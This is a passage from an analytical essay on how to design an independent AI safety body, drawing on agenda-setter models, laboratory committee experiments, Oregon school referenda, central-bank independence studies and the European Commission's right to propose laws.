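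Radio regulation was the opposite case. Broadcasters wanted regulation in the 1920s and faced little organised opposition, then or later. Congress gave the new radio commission wide discretion and few protections against later interference. On this theory, advocates of AI safety who expect support to fall should want an insulated body even if it works less efficiently. Developers who expect to keep their influence have less reason to want one and may prefer a flexible body that they can influence later.

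De Figueiredo also reports Moe's argument, made with Michael Caldwell, that insulation by statute works much better in the United States than in a parliamentary system. In the United States, several institutions must agree to repeal a law, whereas a parliamentary majority can usually repeal one alone. In the published version of his model, de Figueiredo (2002) concluded that the conditions that lead groups to insulate their policies are rare, even in systems with many veto points. Advocates of an insulated body should therefore expect few chances to create one.

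### How long a new government needs to take control

Staggered terms slow down a new government by letting it replace only a few members at a time. If a body has n seats and each term lasts T years, one seat falls vacant every T/n years, provided nobody leaves early. With seven seats and fourteen-year terms, that is one seat every two years, so a four-year government fills two seats. A government that starts with no allies on the body needs four seats for a majority. The first vacancy comes within two years and the fourth comes six years after the first, so gaining a majority takes six to eight years. For any odd number of seats, the average wait for a majority is half the length of a term.

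| Arrangement | A seat falls vacant | Seats filled in four years | Time to a new majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven seats, fourteen-year terms | Every two years | Two | Six to eight years |
| Five seats, five-year terms | Every year | Four | Two to three years |
| Any terms, dismissal at will | Whenever the government chooses | All | A day |

The last row shows that staggered terms have no effect unless members are protected from dismissal, which courts may or may not allow. A government also needs less time to gain a majority if it already has allies on the body. With two sympathetic members out of seven, it needs only two more seats, which takes two to four years.

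The US Federal Reserve's board has this seven-seat design, and the Fed describes the long, staggered terms as a way to insulate the board. But governors often leave early. Leubsdorf (2025) calculated in *Federal Reserve Board* that members who served after the 1936 reorganisation stayed for 6.9 years on average, with a median of 5.3 years. At that average, seven seats produce about one vacancy a year, so a president can expect to appoint a majority within a single term. Jimmy Carter appointed six governors in four years, three times as many as the terms alone would have allowed. Boards with shorter terms give even less protection. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, cites a study that found presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board, which has five members with five-year terms, in about two years on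 average.

The founders of an AI body could reduce early departures by paying members well and choosing terms that people are likely to complete, perhaps eight years. Fourteen years would be a long time in AI anyway, since a member appointed in 2012 would have taken office a decade before ChatGPT was released. The founders could also let an independent panel fill unfinished terms, so that a resignation doesn't give the government an extra appointment. Long terms protect bad appointments as well as good ones, so a government that filled the body with the industry's allies would leave its successor with the same wait of six to eight years.

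### How firms capture a body

Firms can influence members without replacing them, for example by controlling the information they receive. Suppose a test is worth 20 to the public and would cost a developer 10, but the developer reports a cost of 40. A body that cannot check the figure will drop a worthwhile rule. If developers provide access to their models and records voluntarily, they can withdraw it when they dislike a proposal. A legal right to access would prevent this, but the body would then hold the secrets of several rival developers and become an obvious target for spies.

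The body would also need enough skilled people to use its access. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff, while the British one had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. Neither had regulatory powers. Some analysts worried that the institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

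Funding is another way to influence a body. If developers must pay a levy regardless of what the body proposes, they can't threaten to withhold funds. But if the levy replaces a yearly budget vote, elected politicians lose a regular opportunity to question how the body spends the money. If the levy is a fixed share of developers' revenue, a rule that cuts their revenue by 10 per cent also cuts the body's income by 10 per cent. Dividing a fixed total among the developers avoids this, although a developer that pays half the total could still threaten to move abroad.

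Officials may also be lenient with firms they hope to work for. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, which bars them from taking such jobs for some time after they leave. Suppose an official could earn an extra $100,000 a year for ten years by joining a developer. A two-year ban reduces the total from $1 million to $800,000, so most of the incentive remains. The ban would have more effect in AI if two years away made the official's knowledge obsolete, but then good engineers might refuse to join the body. The hope of a job does not always make officials lenient, since a developer may prefer to hire someone with a reputation for rigour.

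The last channel is a shared outlook, which requires no bribes or threats. Regulators and developers who trained together and read the same papers may share assumptions that neither group notices. Outside reviewers, such as safety engineers from aviation or scientists critical of the industry, could question those assumptions. But they would slow the body down, and the people who know frontier models best may belong to the same circle. Review also gives firms another chance to fight a rule. According to Wikisum, Moe listed "objective" assessments of an agency's decisions among the things its opponents demand, and a court struck down the SEC's rule on nominating directors because it found the agency's economic analysis inadequate. So it seems better to let outside reviewers publish criticism that the body must answer than to let them block its proposals.

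### Objections to insulation

Voters cannot remove insulated experts, which is a serious objection to insulating them in a democracy. Lewis illustrates this with Harry Truman, who as a senator in 1938 wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways because transport "should be no political football". As president, Truman found transport policy incoherent and unresponsive to parts of American society, and he came to support a single department under his own control. Lewis argues that as insulated agencies accumulate, presidents become less able to respond to the people who elected them.

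Defenders can reply that a proposing body doesn't make law, because an elected approver can still refuse its proposals. This is a good answer if the body shares the right to propose, but a weaker one if the right is exclusive, because the body can then stop elected politicians from repealing a rule. *Agency Design and Political Control* describes another standard reply, that legislators can keep agencies accountable by choosing their structure and procedures carefully, but treats it as a claim that still needs testing. Insulation is also easier to defend democratically when a government uses it to guard against its own temptations than when it uses it to bind its rivals. The founders could test their motives by asking whether they would accept the same protections if their opponents chose the body's first members.

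Insulated experts can also be wrong for a long time. Expiry dates help, and so does letting the legislature override the body, but an easy override would bring back the temptation the body was created to resist. A delayed override might work better. If a vote to relax a rule took effect only after two years, a government couldn't use it to rescue unprepared developers from an imminent deadline, but a legislature that had really changed its mind could still correct a mistake. A bad rule would stay in force for two years after the vote, so the body should be able to propose urgent corrections that take effect sooner.

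The remaining objection is that a body that resists politicians may provoke them into abolishing it. Lewis studied 416 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, 250 had disappeared, although other agencies usually took over their work. Insulated agencies tended to last longer. He estimated that agencies with fixed terms for appointees had about a 35 per cent chance of surviving for fifty years, against 25 per cent for those without, though this was the weakest of his results on insulation. Creating an agency by statute instead of by executive action raised its chance of survival by 20 to 30 percentage points. Other things being equal, commissions were less durable than agencies with a single head. A change of party in the White House raised the risk of termination by 65 per cent.

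These figures suggest that insulation does not usually provoke abolition, but they may not apply to a body that resists the legislature. Lewis measured insulation from presidents, and he argues that it helped agencies survive because it kept their policies close to what Congress wanted. He also notes that an agency can depart from Congress's wishes only until Congress would rather abolish it than accept the disagreement. In the setter model, suppose a rule of 80 stands, the approver's ideal has fallen to 30, and the approver considers abolishing the body as bad as a rule 25 points from its ideal. The approver would rather abolish the body than accept 80, so the body should propose lowering the rule to 55. If the founders had made abolition as bad for the approver as a rule 40 points from its ideal, for example by establishing the body in a treaty, the body could have held the rule at 70.

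## Laboratory and referendum tests of the power to propose

The setter model predicts that a body with the sole right to propose will choose the proposal it likes best among those its approver will accept, and that a worse fallback for the approver will let the body get more of what it wants. Researchers could test this on real voters in Oregon, where school boards alone wrote the school budgets and state law set a different fallback for each district if voters rejected the budget. Laboratory experiments give one member of a small committee the sole right to propose and compare the committee's decisions with those of committees in which any member may propose.

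### School budgets in Oregon

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon school districts that voted on their budgets for 1971–72. The boards' first proposals averaged $957 per student, while the local part of the fallback averaged $258. A very low fallback would have closed the schools, and the statistical model put the threshold at about $211. Boards with a fallback just below that threshold proposed about 14 per cent more than boards just above it, after allowing for family income, the local tax price and the number of students per family. The margin of error runs from roughly 4 to 25 per cent.

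The effect is in the direction the simple model predicts, but it doesn't follow the model closely. Above the danger line, a fallback 10 per cent higher went with a budget nearly 2 per cent higher, whereas in the simple model a better fallback never helps the board. If turnout is uncertain, the model no longer predicts a clear direction. The boards' leverage seems to have come mainly from the threat that schools would close. An expiring AI rule would give a safety body similar leverage only if the approver thought having no rule would be comparably bad.

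The leverage also depended on a mistake by voters, who behaved as if state grants, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. The grants were part of the fallback, and counting them would have put nearly every district above the danger line. A legislature would probably not make the same mistake about an AI rule, because developers would be eager to explain how well they could manage without the rule.

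One weakness of the comparison between districts is that the fallback was based on 1916 spending, so districts that grew later may have had both a low fallback and more parents who wanted large budgets. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, analysed Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that spending depended on both the characteristics of the median voter and the decisions of boards and administrators.

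Better evidence comes from a change in the law. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as it had the year before, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this guarantee sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The change affected boards across the state, so old differences between districts cannot easily explain the result. The finding also supports the earlier warning that an expiry date gives a body little leverage if the approver can extend the old rule.

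### What happened after a rejection

A board that knew exactly what its voters would accept would never lose a vote, but in 1971 voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal. Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984) reported that Oregon voters approved only 15 of 105 school levies in one month. A state official said that residents tended to vote no the first time, which forced the districts to trim their budgets.

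Of the 42 school boards that lost their first vote in 1971, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 per cent. Even so, 25 of the 42 won on the second attempt, and all the others had won by the fourth. Ladha and colleagues suspect that a defeat brought out supporters who had stayed at home. They cite a survey in a Michigan district where an identical budget passed on the second vote, when more women with school-age children voted. Some opponents in Oregon may also have changed sides as school closures came nearer.

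This is good news for a body whose first proposal fails, but school budgets have supporters who live in the district and can see what they would lose. An AI safety rule has fewer such supporters, particularly once public attention has faded, so a second vote might go no better than the first.

In *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?*, Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues found that New York voters who rejected a school budget one year were neither more nor less likely to reject the next year's, and that boards whose members had longer terms had their budgets rejected less often. Long terms may have given members time to learn what voters would accept, but districts that trust their boards may also be more likely to grant long terms.

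Boards also differ in how large a budget they want. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, examined 544 New York districts in 1975–76, of which 142 failed to pass their first budget. Large districts acted more like the model's budget-maximising setter, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. District size is only a rough proxy for a board's preferences, because larger districts may also have more varied voters. Still, holders of an exclusive right to propose apparently do not all behave the same way.

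### Committees in the laboratory

Experimenters can choose the fallback, the procedure and what each participant wants, so they avoid most of the doubts about Oregon. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, provided a baseline without a setter by having committees choose a point on a two-dimensional grid by majority vote, with any member free to propose amendments. Members earned more when the choice was closer to their own ideal point.

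The best predictor of the result was the core, the set of outcomes that no group with enough votes to replace them would want to replace. In the arrangement that later researchers copied, five members had a core of one point, the grid's equivalent of the median voter's ideal. The committees' choices averaged 4.8 units from this point when the pay was high and more than 20 units when it was low. The core predicted less well in other experiments. McKelvey and Ordeshook report a series with vote trading in which committees chose it less than half the time.

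*Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) kept those preferences and changed who could propose. The participants were business students at the University of Chicago. In some committees any member could propose, while in others only one member, the convener, could put a proposal to the vote. A proposal still needed three of the five votes, and a committee that agreed on nothing would get the point (−200, −200), far from every member's ideal.

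The students earned course credit instead of money. Each competed with the students who held the same position on other committees. The top fifth earned two points towards their final grade, and the next fifth earned one. Two points had about a 10 per cent chance of raising a student's letter grade.

The majority's point was (39, 68). Every member preferred both conveners' ideal points to the fallback, so a convener who could make a single final offer should have got his or her ideal point. The table compares this prediction with the decisions of the 20 committees whose results Kormendi and Plott list.

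| Who could propose | Committees | Predicted move from the majority's point | Average actual move towards the convener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 7 | None | No convener (choices averaged 2.2 units from the majority's point) |
| Only the member at (62, 109) | 5 | 47 units | 6 units |
| Only the member at (165, 32) | 8 | 131 units | 46 units |

The more distant convener got about 35 per cent of the possible gain, and the nearer one got about 12 per cent. The committee that moved furthest towards its convener went 63 per cent of the way, and another chose the majority's point, as if it had no convener.

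Kormendi and Plott themselves made a weaker prediction, that the choice would fall somewhere on the line between the majority's point and the convener's ideal. Their statistical tests supported it, but the prediction would hold whether the convener had almost no influence or complete control. The experiment does show clearly that an exclusive right to propose changes the result.

The economist William Niskanen had argued that a government bureau with a monopoly on proposals could impose whichever policy it liked best among those the legislature preferred to the status quo. Eavey and Miller tested this claim in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*. In their experiments, the monopolist could bargain with the voters but could not impose its favourite policy on them.

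An expert body may not need a monopoly on proposals to influence decisions. In *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, Altfeld and Miller (1984) varied expertise and agenda control in the same committee setting and found that a monopoly on either could shift the committee's choice. Agenda control did so through combative bargaining. This is an argument for giving an AI body access to developers' models and test results even if its founders cannot obtain an exclusive right to propose rules.

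Adding a rival proposer may also change less than the setter model implies. In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) had bureaus compete to make proposals to three-person committees, and found that duplicating a bureau's functions was not enough to produce the expected benefits of competition. If the rivals want similar things, the approver may gain little from having both.

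### Why proposers settle for less

One likely reason is that people refuse offers they find unfair. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Players who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but real players commonly refuse offers of less than about a fifth of the sum. Proposers expect this and typically offer between a third and a half.

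In the earlier example of the setter model, an approver at 50 gains nothing by accepting 80 instead of the fallback of 20, so even mild resentment of the body would make it refuse. If the body got only 35 per cent of the possible gain, as the more distant convener in Chicago did, the rule would be about 60, which is still stricter than the 50 that would result if anyone could propose.

But fairness probably doesn't explain everything. The Chicago students could not easily compare their rewards, because one member's scale went up to millions of points while another's stopped at 10,000, and they were not allowed to mention amounts. They could see whose ideal point a proposal was close to, but not how much anyone would gain. Conveners still got much less than the setter model predicts.

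This may be partly because the convener could not make a final offer. After a rejection, the convener could propose something else, so the other members had good reason to wait. The convener also had a lot to lose from deadlock, since the fallback was terrible for everyone.

If approvers refuse a proposal because it seems greedy, the proposing body should ask for less or give better reasons. If they refuse because they expect a better offer, a legal limit on how often the body may make proposals on the same subject would strengthen its position.

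It may also matter whether approvers can see the proposer's power. Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, studied a designer who could not dictate the decision but could choose the subcommittees, their chairs, their options and their voting rules. The designer could steer the group towards his own preferences, and the participants thought the process was fair. This would be a concern in a safety body, because approvers may not object to a procedure that quietly works against them. Such steering would be easier to notice if the body published the options it considered and dropped.

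A body that uses its exclusive right to propose to keep an old rule in place makes no offer, so none of these reasons for refusing an offer weakens it. The Chicago experiment did not test this power to keep an old rule, because its fallback was as bad for the convener as for everyone else.

### When support changes

The Chicago committees each made one decision, with fixed preferences, and then disbanded. The experiment closest to the problem of fading interest would let a committee approve a strict rule, then change the members' rewards so that they preferred a laxer one. Researchers could then see whether a convener who wanted to keep the rule held out, and whether the other members found a way round the procedure.

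Repeated dealings can change what people decide even when their preferences stay the same. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), committees made a series of decisions under two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences, and their choices moved away from the core over time. A proposing body and a legislature might deal with each other for decades, long enough to retaliate, build trust or learn to ignore each other, so experiments on single decisions may not predict their behavior well.

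The students also could not abolish the convener's position. One of the Chicago committees did adopt a point without the convener's vote, and Kormendi and Plott suspected that its members had misunderstood the convener's powers or that the convener had given them up. A follow-up experiment could let members pay to remove the convener. If the model is right, conveners should ask for less as the price of removal falls.

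Real disputes over AI rules also have higher stakes than the experiments. Fiorina and Plott's low-paid committees chose outcomes much further from the predicted point than their well-paid ones, so behaviour in a dispute over billions of dollars might follow the models more closely. But people with that much at stake would also work harder to change the procedure. The instructions in Chicago banned side payments and physical threats, but real legislators can trade votes on one bill for votes on another. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) found that such trades were easier when transparency let members hold each other to account. A developer can also promise a minister a new data centre, or threaten to build it in another country.

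## Statistical comparisons of independent agencies

Central banks have to resist pressure from governments that want to win elections, so they are better evidence than laboratory experiments with students of how insulation from political pressure works when the stakes are high. Economists also have decades of data on central banks and can judge their results by inflation, which nearly every country measures. But central banks mostly set policy themselves instead of sending proposals to an approver, so we can learn about insulation from their record but not about the right to propose.

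### Scoring a central bank's statute

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compares central banks in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It scores each bank's statute on 16 questions, from 0 for the answer giving the least independence to 1 for the most, and combines the scores into a weighted average.

| Part of the statute | Weight | Examples of answers that score 1 |
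|---|---|---|
| The governor | 0.20 | A term of over eight years; appointment by the bank's own board |
| Making policy | 0.15 | The bank alone decides monetary policy |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices are the main goal, and the bank prevails if other goals conflict with it |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | The bank may not make advances to the government |

Suppose the cabinet appoints the governor (0.25) for seven years (0.75), can dismiss the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and cannot give the governor another government post (1). These four scores average about 0.71, which adds 0.14 to the central bank's total after weighting. In the 1980s, totals ranged from 0.10 in Poland to 0.69 in West Germany, with the United States at 0.48. Rich and poor countries had almost the same median.

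A statute can be a poor guide to how independent an agency is in practice. Argentina's central bank scored above the median for legal independence, and the law gave its governor a four-year term. By tradition, however, the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, so governors lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor, and sent a questionnaire to monetary specialists, getting usable answers for 23 countries. The legal scores correlated modestly with the specialists' answers in industrial countries (0.33) and hardly at all in developing countries (0.06).

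### Independence and inflation

The best-known early study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), compared sixteen rich countries. It found that countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment. Independence therefore seemed to lower inflation with little economic downside. Independence for an AI safety body might have a larger downside, because delaying a model or testing it more thoroughly has direct economic costs.

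Cukierman and colleagues also found that industrial countries whose laws gave central banks more independence had lower inflation. They estimated that moving from Belgium's legal independence score of 0.17 to West Germany's 0.69 was associated with annual inflation about 3 percentage points lower. The margin of error is wide, from less than 1 point to more than 5. In developing countries, legal independence had no detectable association with inflation, but replacing central bank governors often was associated with much higher inflation.

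When the parts of the index were separated, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the result in industrial countries, and the rules on the governor, policymaking and objectives added nothing significant. The parts overlap, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each. Still, this is a reason for concern about protecting an AI body mainly through long terms and limits on dismissal. A lending limit instead forbids the favour that a government is most likely to ask for. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a law that forbids ministers from exempting a developer from a required test.

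### Countries choose their own institutions

The main weakness of these comparisons is selection. Countries that already want low inflation are more likely to create independent central banks, and might have had low inflation anyway. Suppose half of countries strongly dislike inflation and keep it at 3 per cent whatever their laws, while the other half let it run at 8 per cent. If 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second have independent banks, inflation will average 4 per cent in countries with independent banks and 7 per cent in the rest. That gap is as large as the one between the Belgian and West German scores, even though independence has no effect in this example.

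The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reported early critics' argument that a desire for economic stability may lead countries to create independent central banks. Japan shows that a country can want low inflation without having an independent bank. Its legal independence score in the 1980s was only 0.18, but inflation averaged 3 per cent, the same as in West Germany. Cukierman and colleagues attributed the low inflation to an unusually anti-inflationary Ministry of Finance, which strongly influenced the bank.

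The same problem would arise with AI. A country that gives a safety body strong protection probably takes the danger seriously already, so its rules might have been strict without the body.

Inflation can also affect independence. Cukierman and colleagues found a vicious circle, in which high inflation in one decade predicted more frequent changes of central bank governor in the next, and frequent changes predicted higher inflation. To check whether the second link only reflected governments firing governors over current inflation, they predicted each country's turnover from the previous decade's data and related inflation to that prediction. The link remained strong. This check is useful, but it doesn't rule out the influence of lasting national attitudes, which could keep both inflation and turnover high for decades.

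### Comparing countries with themselves

Researchers can control for lasting differences between countries by comparing each country before and after it changes its law. This requires an index that tracks each country's score over time. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) scores 155 countries on 42 criteria, using legislation that goes back to 1923. It counts 370 reforms that changed a central bank's independence, of which 279 increased it and 91 reduced it. The average score rose from 0.44 in the 1950s to 0.67 in 2018–23.

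About a quarter of the reforms reduced the central bank's independence, and the founders of an AI body should expect some later governments to try to weaken it too. Romelli counted 35 increases in independence and only seven reductions from 2016 onward. But *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) cites another count with numerous reductions over the past two decades. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. In another 2026 survey, Eijffinger and de Haan compared several indices, most of them based on the one by Cukierman and colleagues, and found that some banks' ratings differed strikingly between indices.

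*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, estimates the effects of these reforms using data for 1972–2023. Reforms that increased independence strengthened monetary discipline and made central banks more credible. Larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect, and the effect was greater in democracies and in countries that had not reversed earlier reforms. If an AI safety body also needed ten years to become credible, it would do little about the models that prompted its creation.

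This method has its own selection problem, because countries don't reform at random. In *The political economy of reforms in central bank design*, Romelli found that reforms depended on the bank's existing level of independence and what neighbouring countries had done, as well as on IMF loans and democratic reforms. A government that borrows from the IMF often has to cut its deficit, which could lower inflation even without the reform. Inflation may also fall after a reform because the reform came at the worst point of a crisis. Following a country over time removes the effect of a permanent dislike of inflation, but not the effect of a change in attitude that leads to both a new law and lower inflation.

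*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) predicts that reforms will have the largest effect where politicians face intermediate constraints. Politicians who face few constraints can ignore the new law, and where constraints are already strong, policy was probably sound before the reform. Inflation did fall most after reforms in countries with intermediate constraints. This pattern is harder to explain by a general change in attitudes, although those countries may have differed in other ways too.

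They also found signs of what they called a seesaw effect, in which a government that loses control of one policy makes more use of another. Where reforms reduced inflation, public spending tended to rise. A government that could no longer relax an AI safety rule might similarly cut the budget of the agency that enforces it, or give developers subsidies that encourage them to take more risks. A study of the rule's text alone would miss these changes.

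The central-bank evidence still has some value despite these doubts. Eijffinger and de Haan report that most of the recent studies of changes in the law find that more independence goes with lower inflation. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the early comparisons suggested, and it depends on conditions that a statute can't create by itself.

### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

A statute can also stay much the same while the political pressure on a central bank changes greatly. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials in the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon accounted for 160 of them and the Clinton administration for six.

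Frequent contact does not prove that a president is applying pressure, since he may want advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore relied on a well-documented episode from late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and pressed Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair, who reportedly gave in. Votes on the Fed's policy committee fit this account. Between Burns's appointment and the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy than the committee adopted. From the election until Nixon resigned, 12 of the 17 dissents were for easier policy.

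Drechsel then used a statistical model to look for similar episodes, in which contacts increased, interest rates fell and prices rose. He constrained the model to attribute most of the jump in contacts in late 1971 to political pressure. Ten extra contacts in one quarter raised prices by about 4 per cent after several years. Six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would mean 17 contacts, and prices about 7 per cent higher after a decade. He found little sign that the pressure made the economy grow faster, which is what a president would have wanted from it.

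The estimates are imprecise. The 68 per cent interval for prices lies above zero at several points in the forecast, but 68 per cent is a weaker standard than the usual 95. Drechsel's method also assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so his finding is about how large and lasting the rise is. The 7 per cent figure treats all 17 contacts as pressure, and an earlier version of the paper put it above 8 per cent. Handlan (2024), discussing the paper at a conference, pointed to the many other causes of inflation in the 1970s. Drechsel addresses this with a second model that leaves out the contacts and looks for a general inflationary shock in 1971, which raised prices only briefly. To check that his result did not depend on one president, he also added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s to the main model, and prices again rose strongly.

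This approach largely avoids the selection problem in comparisons between countries, because it compares one institution with itself. It also measures pressure directly instead of inferring it from the law. The Fed's governors had fourteen-year terms under both Nixon and Clinton, so long terms alone cannot explain why the two presidents treated the Fed differently.

An AI body could publish a record of its contacts with ministers and developers, which would help outsiders notice pressure from either group. But publicity may also do harm. Drechsel found that political pressure raised inflation expectations more than an ordinary interest rate cut did, probably because people could see the pressure. Developers who saw a minister pressuring a safety body might likewise stop preparing for its deadlines.

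Pressure is common elsewhere too. Jung and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of 118 central banks came under political pressure in an average year, and that strong legal protection did not prevent it. Governments may also attack the protection itself. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan studied about 60 countries and found that populist rhetoric was associated with weaker legal independence but not with early dismissals of governors. An index based only on dismissals would have missed this, and one based on the law would have missed Nixon's calls to Burns.

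### Regulators

Other regulators are harder to compare, because no single number measures how well both a food safety agency and a telephone regulator do their jobs. Fabrizio Gilardi's *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002) adapted the central-bank index to regulators in western Europe. Gilardi scored the position of an agency's head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers to regulate.

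Gilardi found that governments gave more independence to economic regulators, such as those for telecoms and electricity, than to regulators of food safety or the environment. This fits the theory of commitment, since companies will not build power stations if they expect the government to change the prices later. The finding is less encouraging for AI, because investors may not demand a safety body's independence in the same way. Developers want assurance that rules will not become stricter, whereas a safety body needs assurance that the rules will not be loosened.

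The index measures an agency's independence from politicians but not from the companies it regulates. An agency funded from outside the government scores higher than one that depends on the state budget, even if its money comes from those companies, so a captured regulator could get an excellent score.

Legal protection seems to matter in practice. Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found that regulators with more formal independence also had more actual independence. The strength of the rule of law and the number of institutions that had to agree before a law could change also mattered. A government that intends to leave its regulator alone may be more willing to protect the regulator's independence in law, so some of the link between formal and actual independence probably reflects the government's intentions rather than the statute.

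*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2018) compares competition authorities, the agencies that review mergers and prosecute cartels. Authorities with more formal independence made better decisions, while formal accountability to politicians had no clear effect. Competition authorities are a fairly good comparison for an AI body because they deal with large companies that can afford excellent lawyers. But they apply an established law to individual cases, and a body that must keep designing new rules may need more guidance from elected politicians. The selection problem also applies here, because countries that care about competition may give their authorities both more independence and better staff.

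### Surviving and staying active

Insulated American agencies tended to last longer in Lewis's data, but he counted an agency as surviving if it still existed, even if it no longer did its job. His book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) also reports that Congress was more likely to insulate an agency when Congress disagreed with the president. Such an agency may have had strong enough support in Congress from the beginning to last even without insulation.

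Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined both the survival and the activity of international economic organisations. About 52 per cent were alive and working, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and 38 per cent were what she called zombies, which still operated to some extent but made little progress towards their goals. Measuring survival alone would have counted the zombies as successes. Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their staff had more autonomy and they were based in places where skilled people wanted to live.

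Staff also mattered in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2021), in which Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra analysed the survival of 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014. Of the design features they tested, only the size of the secretariat had a significant effect, with larger secretariats helping organisations survive. A large staff can find new tasks when the old ones lose support, and it can lobby governments to keep the organisation going. But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, so hiring more people may not save a body its members no longer care about. And if the staff of an AI safety body keep it going by moving to more popular tasks, it might survive but stop proposing safety rules.

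Ranjit Lall studied performance directly in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), partly by using governments' own evaluations of international organisations. The better performers had more freedom in practice to set their own policies, but their founding documents could not guarantee that freedom. Lall traced it to alliances with other organisations, such as charities and other international bodies, and to technical work that governments found hard to monitor. Because good performance may also earn an organisation more freedom, he added a comparison of international food organisations, in which he could follow the order of events.

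An AI body would have plenty of technical work, but it would need to deliberately seek allies. Academic laboratories could check its tests, for example, and insurers could use its findings to set premiums. These allies would have their own reasons to object if a government tried to silence it.

A study would also need a better measure of activity than survival. Researchers could record how many substantial proposals a body makes each year and whether it keeps making them after public attention fades. A simple count would sometimes mislead, since a body with an exclusive right to propose can protect a strict rule by proposing nothing. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the rule still covered the most capable models. If it did, a year without proposals might mean that the body was doing its job. If developers had found ways around the rule and the body still proposed nothing,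 it would be what Gray calls a zombie.

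## The European Commission's exclusive right to propose laws

The European Commission has held the exclusive right to propose most European laws since 1958. Its proposals need approval from the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states vote. The governments' interest in new rules has risen and fallen more than once since 1958, so the Commission's record can show whether a body with this right keeps proposing laws after those who approve them lose interest. In 2021, the Commission proposed a major law on AI.

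### How the right works

Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, Parliament and the Council can, with a few exceptions, pass a law only if the Commission has proposed it. They may then send the draft back and forth for up to three readings. Pouget explains in *Institutional Context* that in practice they usually settle the text in informal meetings with the Commission, called trilogues. Between 2014 and 2019, 89 per cent of acts needed only one reading.

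Parliament and the Council, which approve EU laws, can each ask the Commission for a proposal, under Articles 225 and 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union respectively. The Commission may refuse, but it must explain why. This resembles a duty to respond, except that here the proposing body must answer the approvers. The requirement only slightly limits the Commission's control over which laws are proposed, because it can refuse a request by sending a letter of explanation.

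After the Commission makes a proposal, the Council can amend it against the Commission's will only by a unanimous vote. A single country that sides with the Commission can therefore block an amendment. If the Commission accepts the change, a qualified majority is enough. This protection weakens at the last stage of the procedure, when a joint committee of the Parliament and the Council can write a common text that the Council may pass by qualified majority.

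The treaties do not expressly give the Commission the power to withdraw a proposal, and Poptcheva (2015), writing for Parliament's research service, called this power controversial. The courts considered it in a dispute over financial aid to countries outside the EU. Parliament and the Council had to pass a separate law each time they granted this aid, which took months. In 2011 the Commission proposed a general law that would let it grant the aid itself. Parliament and the Council agreed in 2013 to keep passing a law for each case, so the Commission withdrew its proposal. The Council sued, and ten member states supported it.

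In *Council v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled for the Commission but limited its power to withdraw proposals. The Commission may withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted, but this does not give it a veto over legislation. It must tell the approvers its reasons and support them with evidence if they go to court. An amendment that defeats the proposal's purpose justifies withdrawal, provided the Commission has first considered the approvers' concerns. In this case, the amendment would have kept the case-by-case decisions that the proposal was meant to end. *Curtailing the Commission's right to withdraw* (Ankersmit, 2015) points out that the Court examined the substance of the Commission's reasons, so the approvers can challenge those reasons as well as the procedure.

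An AI body with the same power could withdraw a proposal for mandatory testing if the approver tried to turn it into a law that merely encouraged testing. It probably could not withdraw the proposal just because the approver preferred a somewhat laxer threshold. Withdrawal restores the fallback, so a threat to withdraw is credible only if the body prefers the fallback to the amended law. When a subject has no rules yet, the fallback is no law, and the body would often prefer a weak law to that.

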